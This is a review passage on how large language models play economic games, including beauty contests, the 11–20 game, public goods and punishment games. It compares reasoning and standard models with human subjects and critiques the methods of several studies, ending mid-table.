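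Kader and Lee also had 11 copies of the same model play ten rounds. After each round, they told every copy the average, the target and whether it had won. With p = 2/3, all six models lowered their guesses, Gemini 1.5 Flash to about 15 and the others to close to 0. With p = 4/3, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 100. The reasoning models generally got there faster, and o1-preview was the fastest.

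Kader and Lee interpret this as models learning to reason at higher levels, but much simpler behaviour would produce the same curve. Suppose every copy starts at 33.3 and then repeats the previous round's target. Each guess is two-thirds of the last, so the group reaches 33.3 × (2/3)⁹, or about 0.9, by round ten without any copy considering how the others will react. Nagel's students also approached 0 without reasoning more deeply over time, so falling guesses are weak evidence of deeper reasoning in models too.

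### A game with a different solution every round

The second game, by the economists Costa-Gomes and Crawford, has two players with different targets and limits on their guesses. The closer a player's guess is to their own multiplier times the other's guess, the more points they earn, up to 300. In one of the game's 16 rounds, player 1 guesses a number from 100 to 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and player 2 guesses a number from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 1.5.

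A level-1 player 1 expects a random opponent to average 300 and guesses 150. A level-1 player 2 expects an average of 500 and would guess 750 but is limited to 500. A level-2 player 1 anticipates that 500 and guesses 250. Player 1 guesses 112.5 at level 3, 187.5 at level 4 and the equilibrium of 100 at level 5. Because the guesses jump up and down, the levels are much easier to tell apart than in the beauty contest, where the guesses get closer together as the level rises. The multipliers and limits also change from round to round, so remembering a number from one round is little help in most others.

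GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not play the game because they almost always got the best reply wrong, even when told the opponent's guess. The other four models played all 16 rounds 100 times, without feedback. The table compares the τ estimates for these four with those from the basic beauty contest and from the third game, the 11–20 money request game.

| | Beauty contest | Two-target game | 11–20 game | 11–20, fixed cost |
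|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | – | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 | 2.45 |

In the two-target game, o1-preview scored about one step higher than the 88 human subjects, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (1.78 to 4.08 for the model and 0.81 to 3.00 for people). o1-preview also gave more equilibrium answers than people did in 12 of the 16 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 10, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in four and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three.

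### The 11–20 money request game

In the 11-20 money request game, which the economists Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe and needs no thought about the opponent, so it counts as level 0. The best reply to 20 is 19, which earns 39, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. The best reply to 11 is 20, so the best replies form a cycle and no pair of numbers is an equilibrium.

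In equilibrium, players randomise so that every number they use earns 20 on average. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20, so that probability must be 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, asked eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to play this game 1,000 times each between February and April 2024. The advanced models mostly asked for 20 (level 0) or 19 (level 1), while a typical human subject asks for 17 (level 3). GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its answers varied more widely than people's. Telling the models to think step by step hardly affected the largest ones. GPT-4 reasoned even less deeply when the prompt was in Chinese.

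Kader and Lee found the same pattern in newer models. They estimated that people reason 3.14 steps ahead and that no model exceeds 1.21. Their level-k estimates, however, put Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at or above the human level. The model's answers formed several separate peaks, which a Poisson distribution can't reproduce, so its estimated τ of 1.00 steps is probably too low. They also counted any request of 15 or less as random, although a player in equilibrium asks for 15 a quarter of the time.

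A low score in this game may also come from caution. Asking for 17 instead of 20 gives up three certain shekels, which pays off only if more than 15% of opponents ask for 18. A player can think three steps ahead but still take the 20 because they doubt that the opponent will do the same. Arad and Rubinstein's third version removes part of this problem by paying 17 for every number below 20, so going lower costs nothing extra. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4's estimate rose from 0.00 to 1.64 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's from 1.00 to 1.89, although Kader and Lee attribute part of the rise to a better statistical fit. Caution seems a poor explanation for the older models, because Gao and colleagues saw no change in GPT-4's or Claude 3 Opus's answers.

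### Are models reasoning or remembering?

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game because it is newer and less famous than the beauty contest. They asked the models to write out the instructions for various games. The models perfectly reproduced the instructions for the classic games, including games that test the same kind of reasoning, but couldn't reproduce those for the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues conclude that the good results in earlier studies may come partly from memorisation.

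The evidence from standard models fits this fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's depth falls from 2.87 in the famous game to 0.69 and 0.00 in the two obscure ones. GPT-4's depth falls from 2.39 to 0.56 when p changes from 2/3 to 1/2, as expected if it keeps guessing numbers that suit the familiar version.

But the games differ in difficulty as well as fame. The two-target game requires harder arithmetic, which GPT-4 got wrong before any prediction was involved. In the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues found that some of the larger models misunderstood the rules, and Kader and Lee had to make the instructions more explicit because some models didn't know the best reply to 11. A drop in reasoning depth from one game to another may therefore reflect confusion about the rules. Guesses stayed low in the disguised two-player contest of Trencsenyi and colleagues, which is also evidence against pure recall.

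The objection that models memorise answers is weaker for reasoning models. A memorised 0 or 22 isn't a legal answer in the two-target game, and o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 still did about as well as people or better. They may have learned the method from texts about the beauty contest, but applying a method to new numbers is what the test is supposed to measure. The 11–20 game is also becoming less obscure, because every new paper that prints its instructions makes it easier for the next generation of models to recall.

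### One model, many depths

Lu found that models reason at levels 0 to 1 in the beauty contest, which seems to contradict Kader and Lee. The obvious explanation is that Lu's models are older. The nine include Llama 2, Claude 1, Claude 2, PaLM and GPT-3.5, and the preprint, *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (2024), already reports the same range. Model size may also matter, since Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi report in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) that larger models play the repeated contest more strategically.

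Age and size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 appears in all of these studies except the last. It also appears in the work of Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, who had it play with p = 0.8. Its depth varies with almost everything else:

| Source | What GPT-4 played | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Beauty contest, p = 0.8, number only | 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same, reasoning step by step first | 1.25 |
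| Lu | Beauty contest, p = 2/3, random range, against other models | 0 to 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 11–20 game | 0 to 1 |
| Kader and Lee | Beauty contest, p = 2/3, 11 players | 2.39 |
| Kader and Lee | The same, number of players unstated | 0.83 |

Several successive versions of the model were called "GPT-4", so this comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, two pairs of rows come from the same researchers and differ only in the prompt. Asking the model to reason first added one step, and leaving out the number of players removed one and a half steps.

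The scoring matters too. Lu and Zhang and colleagues both convert a guess into a depth by asking how often the midpoint of the range has to be multiplied by p to reach it:

depth = log(guess ÷ midpoint) ÷ log(p).

Nagel's students guessed 36.73 on average, which gives a depth of 0.76 by this formula. Kader and Lee's τ for the same students is 0.00. The choice of formula can therefore affect whether a model appears to reason more deeply than people.

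Lu's design also makes recall less useful. In the data, which come from an earlier study by Guo and colleagues, guesses can range from 0 to a random upper limit of at most 1,000. If the limit is 600, the midpoint is 300 and a level-1 player guesses 200. A model that repeated 33 from memory would score above level 5. The scores stayed between 0 and 1, so these older models were probably not repeating familiar numbers, and their low scores may be closer to what they could work out.

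The studies disagree less than they seem to. Standard models from 2023 and 2024 reason about one step ahead unless the wording or familiarity of the game helps them. Reasoning models usually think two or more steps ahead in the beauty contest and at least one and a half in the two-target game, but not that far in the 11–20 game.

### Making a model predict before it chooses

Researchers can also build the reasoning steps into the procedure. In K-Level Reasoning, the method of Zhang and colleagues, a program with k = 2 opens a separate conversation for each opponent, gives the model that opponent's past moves and has it predict the opponent's next choice. The program then gives the model these predictions and has it make its own choice. With k = 3, each simulated opponent first receives predictions of what every other player will do. Against four opponents, following the procedure literally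 takes 5 calls to the model per decision with k = 2 and 21 with k = 3.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 in a ten-round contest with five players and p = 0.8. One player used one prompting method and the other four all used another. In the first round, GPT-4's average guess corresponded to a depth of 0.25 without the method, 1.18 with k = 2 and 1.89 with k = 3. Their k = 1 involves no prediction, so it is level 0 in the usual numbering, and each layer of prediction added close to one level, as intended. They note that 1.89 is almost the same as the newspaper readers' 1.91, but the readers played with p = 2/3, and people may not reason equally far in both versions.

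K-Level Reasoning with k = 2 also did better, winning 65% of rounds on average across all types of opponent, compared with 16% for GPT-4 answering directly and 42% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. (Everyone who ties counts as a winner, so equal players can each win more than 20%.) GPT-4 won 40% when asked, within one conversation, to predict its opponents' choices before making its own. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain. K-Level Reasoning used about eight times as much text as direct answers, but a method in which the model repeatedly criticises its own plan used even more and won 37%.

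Reasoning more steps ahead helped only against opponents who also reasoned ahead. Moving from k = 2 to k = 3 raised the win rate against k = 2 opponents from 52% to 60%, but lowered it against direct players from 82% to 77%. These differences are uncertain because each pairing played only ten games, but they match level-k theory, in which a player does best by reasoning one level above its opponents.

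Against four programmed opponents that always repeated the previous round's target, a player could win by noticing the pattern and choosing a slightly lower number. GPT-4 won 1% of rounds when it answered directly and 75% when it used K-Level Reasoning. When the opponents varied randomly around that target, most of the advantage disappeared, with win rates of 6% for direct answers and 18% for K-Level Reasoning.

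Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of GPT-4 both cooperated in all ten games when neither made predictions, and defected in all ten when both used k = 3. Defection is a dominant strategy in a single game, so a prediction can't change which move has the higher payoff. But making one may have led the model to compare the payoffs, which it perhaps hadn't done when it answered without predicting.

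## One-shot cooperation with and without step-by-step reasoning

GPT-4's switch to defection in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues raises the question of whether reasoning generally makes models less cooperative. Li and Shirado tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). They had GPT-4o play a public goods game with and without reasoning, compared ten models in six games, and then put reasoning and non-reasoning models in the same groups. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

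### GPT-4o with and without reasoning

In this version of the public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either contribute everything or keep everything. The pot doubles and the players split it equally, so the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 0.5 and contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 50 points whatever the others do. If all four contribute, each ends with 200 points, and if nobody does, each ends with 100. A lone free-rider ends with 250, and the three contributors end with 150 each.

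GPT-4o played 100 times in each condition. Without reasoning, it contributed 96% of the time. In the chain-of-thought condition, it had to write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. With five or six steps, the contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In the reflection condition, GPT-4o answered as usual and then received the message "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Reflecting lowered the rate by 57.7%, to roughly 40%.

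These drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the prompts changed more than the amount of reasoning. The reflection message directs attention to the outcomes, and asking a model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. In Li and Shirado's example chain of thought, the last of the five steps is to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest. GPT-4o added the goal of maximising its own points while reasoning, as the game's instructions did not include it. Keeping the points is the right answer given that goal.

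The game is also not quite one-shot. Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain, to avoid the drop in cooperation that usually comes at the end of a game. GPT-4o may have contributed in the hope of being repaid later, so its 96% cooperation rate doesn't measure generosity alone. But the wording was the same in every condition, so it can't explain why cooperation fell with step-by-step reasoning.

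### Quick decisions in people

The title comes from a 2012 paper in *Nature* by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. They found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more, and that people under time pressure were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection can suppress the impulse.

The correlation between speed and giving is weak evidence for this, because fast deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways. Experiments with time pressure are a better test, because the experimenter decides who has to answer quickly. Li and Shirado describe the results of later experiments as mixed. They cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand that supports the theory, but also an experiment from the same year by Capraro and Cococcioni in which extreme time pressure made people more selfish. So even if models become less cooperative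 when they reason, it isn't clear that people do too.

The causes may also differ. Li and Shirado suggest that the models' quick generosity comes from training that rewards answers people approve of. They suspect the greed comes from reasoning techniques that originated in competitive games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

### Ten models in six games

The second experiment compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of five developers, again with 100 answers per model and game. Besides the public goods game, the models played:

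- **Dictator game:** The model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** Both players have 100 points and can give them all to the other, who receives double. Mutual giving leaves each with 200 and mutual keeping with 100. A player who gives and gets nothing back ends with 0, and the other with 300.
- **Ultimatum game:** A partner offers the model a share of 100 points. The model states the lowest offer it would accept, and a lower offer leaves both with nothing.
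- **Second-party punishment:** The model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back. It can pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner.
- **Third-party punishment:** The model can pay the same price to punish a player who took points from someone else.

The table gives the average number of points for the dictator and ultimatum games. For the other games, it gives the percentage of answers in which the model cooperated or punished.

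| | Dictator: points given | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum: lowest offer accepted | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 | 10.0 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 42.0 | 16 | 20 | 6.8 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 | 3 | 2 | 7.6 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 | 10.0 | 90 | 95 |
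| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 | 0 | 0 | 21.9 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 | 20.1 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1 | 96 | 93 | 22.1 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.0 | 100 | 64 | 27.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 21.2 | 57 | 59 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, although DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with. Reasoning models also punished their own partner less in all five families, but in the other two punishment games, the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts. The abstract's claim that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement" is therefore accurate for cooperation but too strong for norm enforcement. These games test only whether a model punishes a given offender, whereas in *Corrupted by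 Reasoning* (2025), models choose whether to play under rules that allow punishment.

A preference for the first option may have inflated some of the non-reasoning models' scores. In the four games with two options, cooperating or punishing was always Option A. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 388. If these models tend to pick the first option when they answer without thinking, reasoning could lower their cooperation just by making them read the payoffs. Li and Shirado acknowledge that future work should randomise the order. The preference can't be the whole explanation, because giving also fell with reasoning in all five model families in the dictator game, which has no lettered options, and GPT-4o chose Option A only 13% of the time in second-party punishment.

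The dictator game results also give reason to doubt that "greed" is the right word for o1's behavior. A selfish player would give nothing, but o1 gave 42 points on average and gave nothing in only 16% of its answers. Yet it contributed only 20% of the time in the public goods game, where giving up 50 points brings the other three players a total of 150. A player who is generous in one game but not the other may be worried about being the only contributor. If that explains the difference, o1 is closer to a conditional cooperator who expects little from others than to a free-rider. The contribution table that Fischbacher and colleagues gave their students could distinguish the two types, but Li and Shirado didn't use one.

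### Groups with different shares of reasoning models

In the third experiment, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from o1 and GPT-4o players, with zero to four o1 players per group. They ran each combination 100 times. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game, and each player received 100 new points every round. After each round, the players learned what the others had chosen and earned. They didn't know how many rounds there would be.

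GPT-4o groups contributed almost every time, and o1 groups about 20% of the time throughout. People usually start at around half and then decline, unlike either model. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. GPT-4o cooperated less over time when playing with o1. o1 cooperated slightly more when playing with GPT-4o, which fits the idea that o1's defection depends partly on how it predicts others will act.

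Li and Shirado report average total earnings of 3,932 points for GPT-4o groups and 740 for o1 groups. These figures seem to leave out the starting points, since a group that kept everything for ten rounds would have 4,000. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so 740 points correspond to 7.4 contributions out of 40, or 18.5%, which is close to the reported cooperation rate. The reported earnings differ by a factor of about five, but with the starting points included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740, so the GPT-4o groups earned about two-thirds more.

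In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. This is weak evidence of o1's skill, because a player who keeps their points always earns exactly 100 points more in a round than a player in the same group who contributes. A better measure of success is whether o1 earned more than it would have by cooperating. Groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

### Is reasoning the cause?

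Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is a poor test of whether reasoning itself lowers cooperation, because any difference in their training could also have affected how they play. OpenAI released the models seven months apart, and Li and Shirado can only assume that they share most of their training. Prompting GPT-4o to reason avoids this problem by keeping the model the same, although the prompts themselves may have made it more likely to defect.

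Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B provide the best evidence, since each played with its thinking mode off and on. Thinking reduced cooperation in both, but by very different amounts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 96% and Qwen's from 100% to 0%. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't lead to defection. How a model plays after thinking about the payoffs presumably depends on its goal in the game, which the prompt doesn't specify.

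Reasoning lowered cooperation in these one-shot games, but the size of the effect depended on the model, and for Claude it was close to zero. A reasoning model is not necessarily less cooperative than a non-reasoning one. Claude with thinking cooperated far more than DeepSeek-V3 without it.

### Post-training and memory of past rounds

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training to find out which stage changes cooperation. The base model has only learned to predict text. The fine-tuned model has also learned from example answers, and the aligned model has had further training on human preferences or other rewards.

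Copies of each model played seven games against one another for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and told them to maximise their long-run points. Averaged over the six games with two options, the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in fine-tuned models and 10.9 in aligned ones. Many of the same researchers had named this effect in *The Memory Curse* (2026). This may be because a defection stays visible for 40 rounds instead of two, which gives models that retaliate more to retaliate against.

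Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the memory curse. All seven fine-tuned and all seven aligned models cooperated less with the longer history, so the curse seems well supported for models of this kind. The comparison with base models is harder to interpret. The table gives contribution rates in the public goods game with 40 visible rounds. The MPCR is 0.5, as in Li and Shirado's game, but the groups have three or five players.

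| | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.3% | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| SmolLM2 | 100.0% | 37.8% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.9% | 37.5% | 4.3% |
| InternLM2 | 35.3% | 33.4% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 14.7% | 45.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 98.5% | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48.8% | 51.8% | 90.2% |

On average, contributions fell from 57% in base models to 36% in aligned ones. Three base models that contributed almost every time account for the whole drop. In the other four families, the average rose from 26% to 44%. SmolLM2's base model cooperated at least 99% of the time in five games, whatever the payoffs, which looks more like a bias toward one option than a willingness to cooperate. A model that doesn't respond to the payoffs probably doesn't respond to the history either, so part of the "amplification" may just be models learning to respond to the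 prompt. Only two base models clearly cooperated less with a longer history. Post-training made this decline larger in Nemotron-Cascade and smaller in InternLM2.

The evidence that post-training lowers cooperation is more consistent in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where the aligned model cooperated less than its base model in six of the seven model families. In the exception, Nemotron-Cascade, the cooperation rate rose only from about 1% to 3%.

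Every model in the main experiment had to give a rationale before choosing, so these results don't show what happens when reasoning is switched on or off. They are relevant to Li and Shirado's suspicion that models pick up selfishness from how developers train them to reason. Nemotron-Cascade's separate stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and software repair each changed average cooperation across five games by no more than five points, in both one-shot and repeated play. An earlier stage that rewarded following instructions raised it by 11 points in one-shot games and by almost 15 in repeated games with the long history. However, this is a single model family, and its fine-tuning had already included examples of reasoning.

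One-shot results were also a poor guide to repeated play. Aligned models contributed 8.6 points more than fine-tuned ones in the one-shot public goods game, but 0.8 points less over 200 rounds with the long history. Separately, Liu and colleagues gave models the same invented histories and said either that this was the last round or that another was 99% likely. Contributions averaged 73.7% when it was the last round and 73.2% when another was likely. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy in the last round, so these models either didn't detect the difference or didn't adjust to it. If GPT-4o is similar, Li and Shirado's vague wording about future interaction made little difference, but much larger models may well respond more to it.

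### Two models in a threshold game

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (ICLR workshop, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3-8B in a game where contributions bring no return until the group has invested enough. Qwen moved towards free-riding and its groups stagnated, while Llama's groups reached the profitable stage. The paper describes Qwen as strong at reasoning and Llama as more intuitive, and concludes that high intelligence doesn't guarantee cooperation.

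The comparison of Qwen and Llama provides one counterexample, which is enough to show that the more capable model isn't always the more cooperative one. It doesn't show that better reasoning caused the lower cooperation, because the two models come from different developers and differ in their training data, fine-tuning and much else. Even if reasoning and cooperation were unrelated, the better reasoner of two models would be the less cooperative one about half the time. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of thinking before answering, because neither model is a reasoning model in the sense used for o1.

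"Rationality" may also be the wrong name for Qwen's problem. In a threshold game, contributing can benefit even a selfish player. In a hypothetical game, four players have 20 tokens each, and the pot gives every player 30 tokens if it reaches 40 and nothing otherwise. If the other three have put in 30, a player who adds the missing 10 ends with 40 tokens, while one who keeps everything ends with 20. A selfish player should therefore contribute if they expect the others to contribute enough, and groups can fail to reach the threshold because nobody expects this.

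The paper's results on communication fit this explanation. Cooperation rose substantially and became more stable when players promised specific amounts that the others could check, but vague slogans helped little. Players can use specific promises to work out how close the group will get to the threshold. Mixed groups were also more likely to escape the deadlock. In Li and Shirado's game, by contrast, there is no threshold, and adding o1 to a group of GPT-4o players only lowered the group's earnings.

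## Repeated public goods games with a choice of punishment

In the public goods games described so far, players could respond to a free-rider only by contributing less, which also hurt everyone who cooperated. Human groups do much better when players can pay to reduce a particular player's payoff, which economists call costly punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let language model agents choose each round whether to join a group with this option. They ran the games between January and March 2025 with four standard models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) and three reasoning models (o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, the last at three reasoning settings).

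### How a round works

Seven agents, all copies of the same model, play 15 rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent joins either the group with sanctions or the group without them.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in its own group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among that group's members.
3. Each agent receives another 20 tokens. Agents in the group without sanctions simply keep them. Agents in the group with sanctions see what the other members contributed and can spend these tokens on them. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1. A punishment also costs 1 token but takes 3 from the recipient.

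The agents then see everyone's choices and payoffs in both groups. The program reshuffles the players' labels every round, so an agent can't build a relationship with a particular player or take revenge on one.

In the paper's example, an agent contributes 15 tokens in a group of two, and its partner contributes 5. The pot of 20 becomes 32, so each gets 16. The agent then spends 1 token on a sanction and receives 1 reward token. Its payoff for the round is

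(20 − 15) + 32/2 + (20 − 1) + 1 = 41.

If the sanction was a punishment, the partner ends with 15 + 16 + 19 − 3 = 47 and is still ahead. But the punishment only has to make contributing more attractive than not contributing. If the partner had contributed 10 more tokens, it would have received 8 of them back, for a net loss of 2, which is less than the 3 it lost to punishment.

Deterring free riding takes more punishment in a larger group because the marginal per capita return is lower. With seven members, the return is 1.6/7, or about 0.23, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. Canceling that gain takes six punishment tokens. If nobody punishes, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens when all seven contribute everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

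### Who pays for the punishment?

Suppose that one of seven agents contributes nothing, and that six punishment tokens would persuade it to contribute 20 from then on. Each of the others would gain about 4.6 tokens per round. An agent that paid for all six punishment tokens would recover the cost after two rounds, but it would do better still if somebody else paid. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and a player who contributes 20 tokens but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free-rider.

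In the last round, punishment can't affect later contributions, so a selfish player won't pay for it. If the players know how many rounds there are, backward induction extends this to every earlier round. Standard theory therefore predicts that nobody punishes, the threat of punishment isn't credible, and the group with sanctions does no better than the group without them.

People behave very differently. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, which Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had published in *Science* in 2006. They had 84 students in Erfurt play 30 rounds in populations of 12, with the same payoffs. At first, only 37% chose the group with sanctions. They punished heavily and earned 38.1 tokens, against 44.4 in the other group. But contributions rose in the group with sanctions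 and collapsed in the other, and from round five onwards a high contributor in the group with sanctions earned more than a free-rider in the group without. By the last round, 93% had joined the group with sanctions, and they contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens.

About 63% of the students who switched to the group with sanctions started punishing at once, although they could have left it to others (second-order free-riding). Punishing also cost less as free-riders became rarer. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't.

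The students spent 1.66 tokens on punishment for every token they spent on rewards. Each punishment token a student received was associated with a 0.44-token increase in their next contribution, while rewards had no detectable effect. In a follow-up, Gürerk offered a group in which players could only reward each other, and its cooperation deteriorated. He points out that rewards mostly go to people who already contribute and that players have to keep paying them, while a threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone complies.

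The main result has held up well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of them, a large majority ended up in the group with sanctions, where they contributed and earned more. In Oxford only 64% ended up in that group, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings wasn't statistically significant. The students' initial reluctance to join the group with sanctions didn't replicate, as between 53% and 69% chose it in the first round.

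### What the models did

The table gives averages over all 15 rounds. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment token destroys 4 tokens. Without punishment, the average payoff would therefore be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, which is how the last column is calculated.

| | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round | Payoff without punishment |
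|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
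| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |

Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model. This difference doesn't establish that reasoning causes free-riding, especially since o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings.

The paper also claims that standard models earned more, but this isn't true of GPT-4o mini. It contributed more than GPT-4o but earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini at its low setting, apparently because its agents punished each other so much. The most extreme case is o3-mini at its high setting, whose agents contributed well over half of their tokens and still earned less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The gaps between the last two columns only roughly measure how much punishment reduced earnings, because the paper's per-round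 and cumulative payoffs don't always match.

Llama matched the contribution level of people in the group with sanctions, which was 18.3 tokens. This comparison is fair for Llama, whose agents almost always chose that group. For o1-mini, it exaggerates the difference from people, because those in the group without sanctions contributed only 2.9 tokens on average.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns:

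- The four standard models became more cooperative. One Llama agent contributed 10 tokens in round 1, 18 in round 3 and 20 by round 6.
- o1-mini became less cooperative, and its agents left the group with sanctions.
- o3-mini at its low and medium settings hardly changed. In one game at the medium setting, every agent reportedly contributed 10 tokens round after round.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

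The last pattern is based on very little data. The researchers ran the other models five times each but these two only once, because o1-preview cost $55 per run. The seven agents in a game respond to one another, so even five runs provide only five independent observations per model.

o1-mini moved in the opposite direction to people, and one agent's record suggests why. In round 1, it joined the group with sanctions, contributed 10 tokens and lost so many to punishment that it reported a negative payoff. It switched groups in round 2 and contributed nothing. By its own account, the others had also contributed around 10, so it seems to have lost tokens for doing what everybody else did. That gives an agent a reason to leave but no reason to contribute more.

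Newer models have similar problems. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most, but causation could run in either direction, since a group with falling contributions also has more free-riders to punish. Comparing games with and without punishment gives better evidence that the option itself does harm. In the older Qwen 2.5 family, Teo found that punishment brought no gain at any model size and fell more heavily on higher contributors.

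### Do the models understand deterrence?

All nine model configurations used rewards more than punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think this raises doubts about whether language models understand deterrence. However, the ratio of punishments to rewards is a poor test of that. GPT-4o agents always contributed more than 5 tokens, so there were hardly any free-riders to deter, whereas the human ratio comes from groups that started with plenty of them. A better test would be to put a free-rider into a group of GPT-4o agents and see whether they punish it.

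Rewards can also work as an incentive if they depend on contributions. One o1-preview agent reported receiving 19 reward tokens in a single round after contributing everything, more than the 15.4 it could have gained by free-riding in a group of seven. But Llama agents sometimes rewarded everyone equally, which gives no agent a reason to contribute.

Llama's cooperation may not have depended on the sanctions at all. The researchers varied the rules in single test runs, and Llama contributed between 18.5 and 18.8 tokens when a punishment took away 1 token instead of 3, when punishing cost 3 tokens instead of 1, and when the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5. They present this as evidence that their findings are robust. It is, but it also suggests that Llama contributes by default, with little regard to the incentives. o1-mini did respond to the multiplier, but oddly, it contributed 5.4 tokens at 1.6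 and only 1.4 at 2.5, where cooperation benefits the group most.

### The reasons agents give

The agents had to justify every decision. GPT-4o then sorted each justification into one or more of 15 categories. The table shows how often four kinds of reason appeared when agents decided how much to contribute.

| Reason | Increasingly cooperative models | Increasingly defecting model |
|---|---|---|
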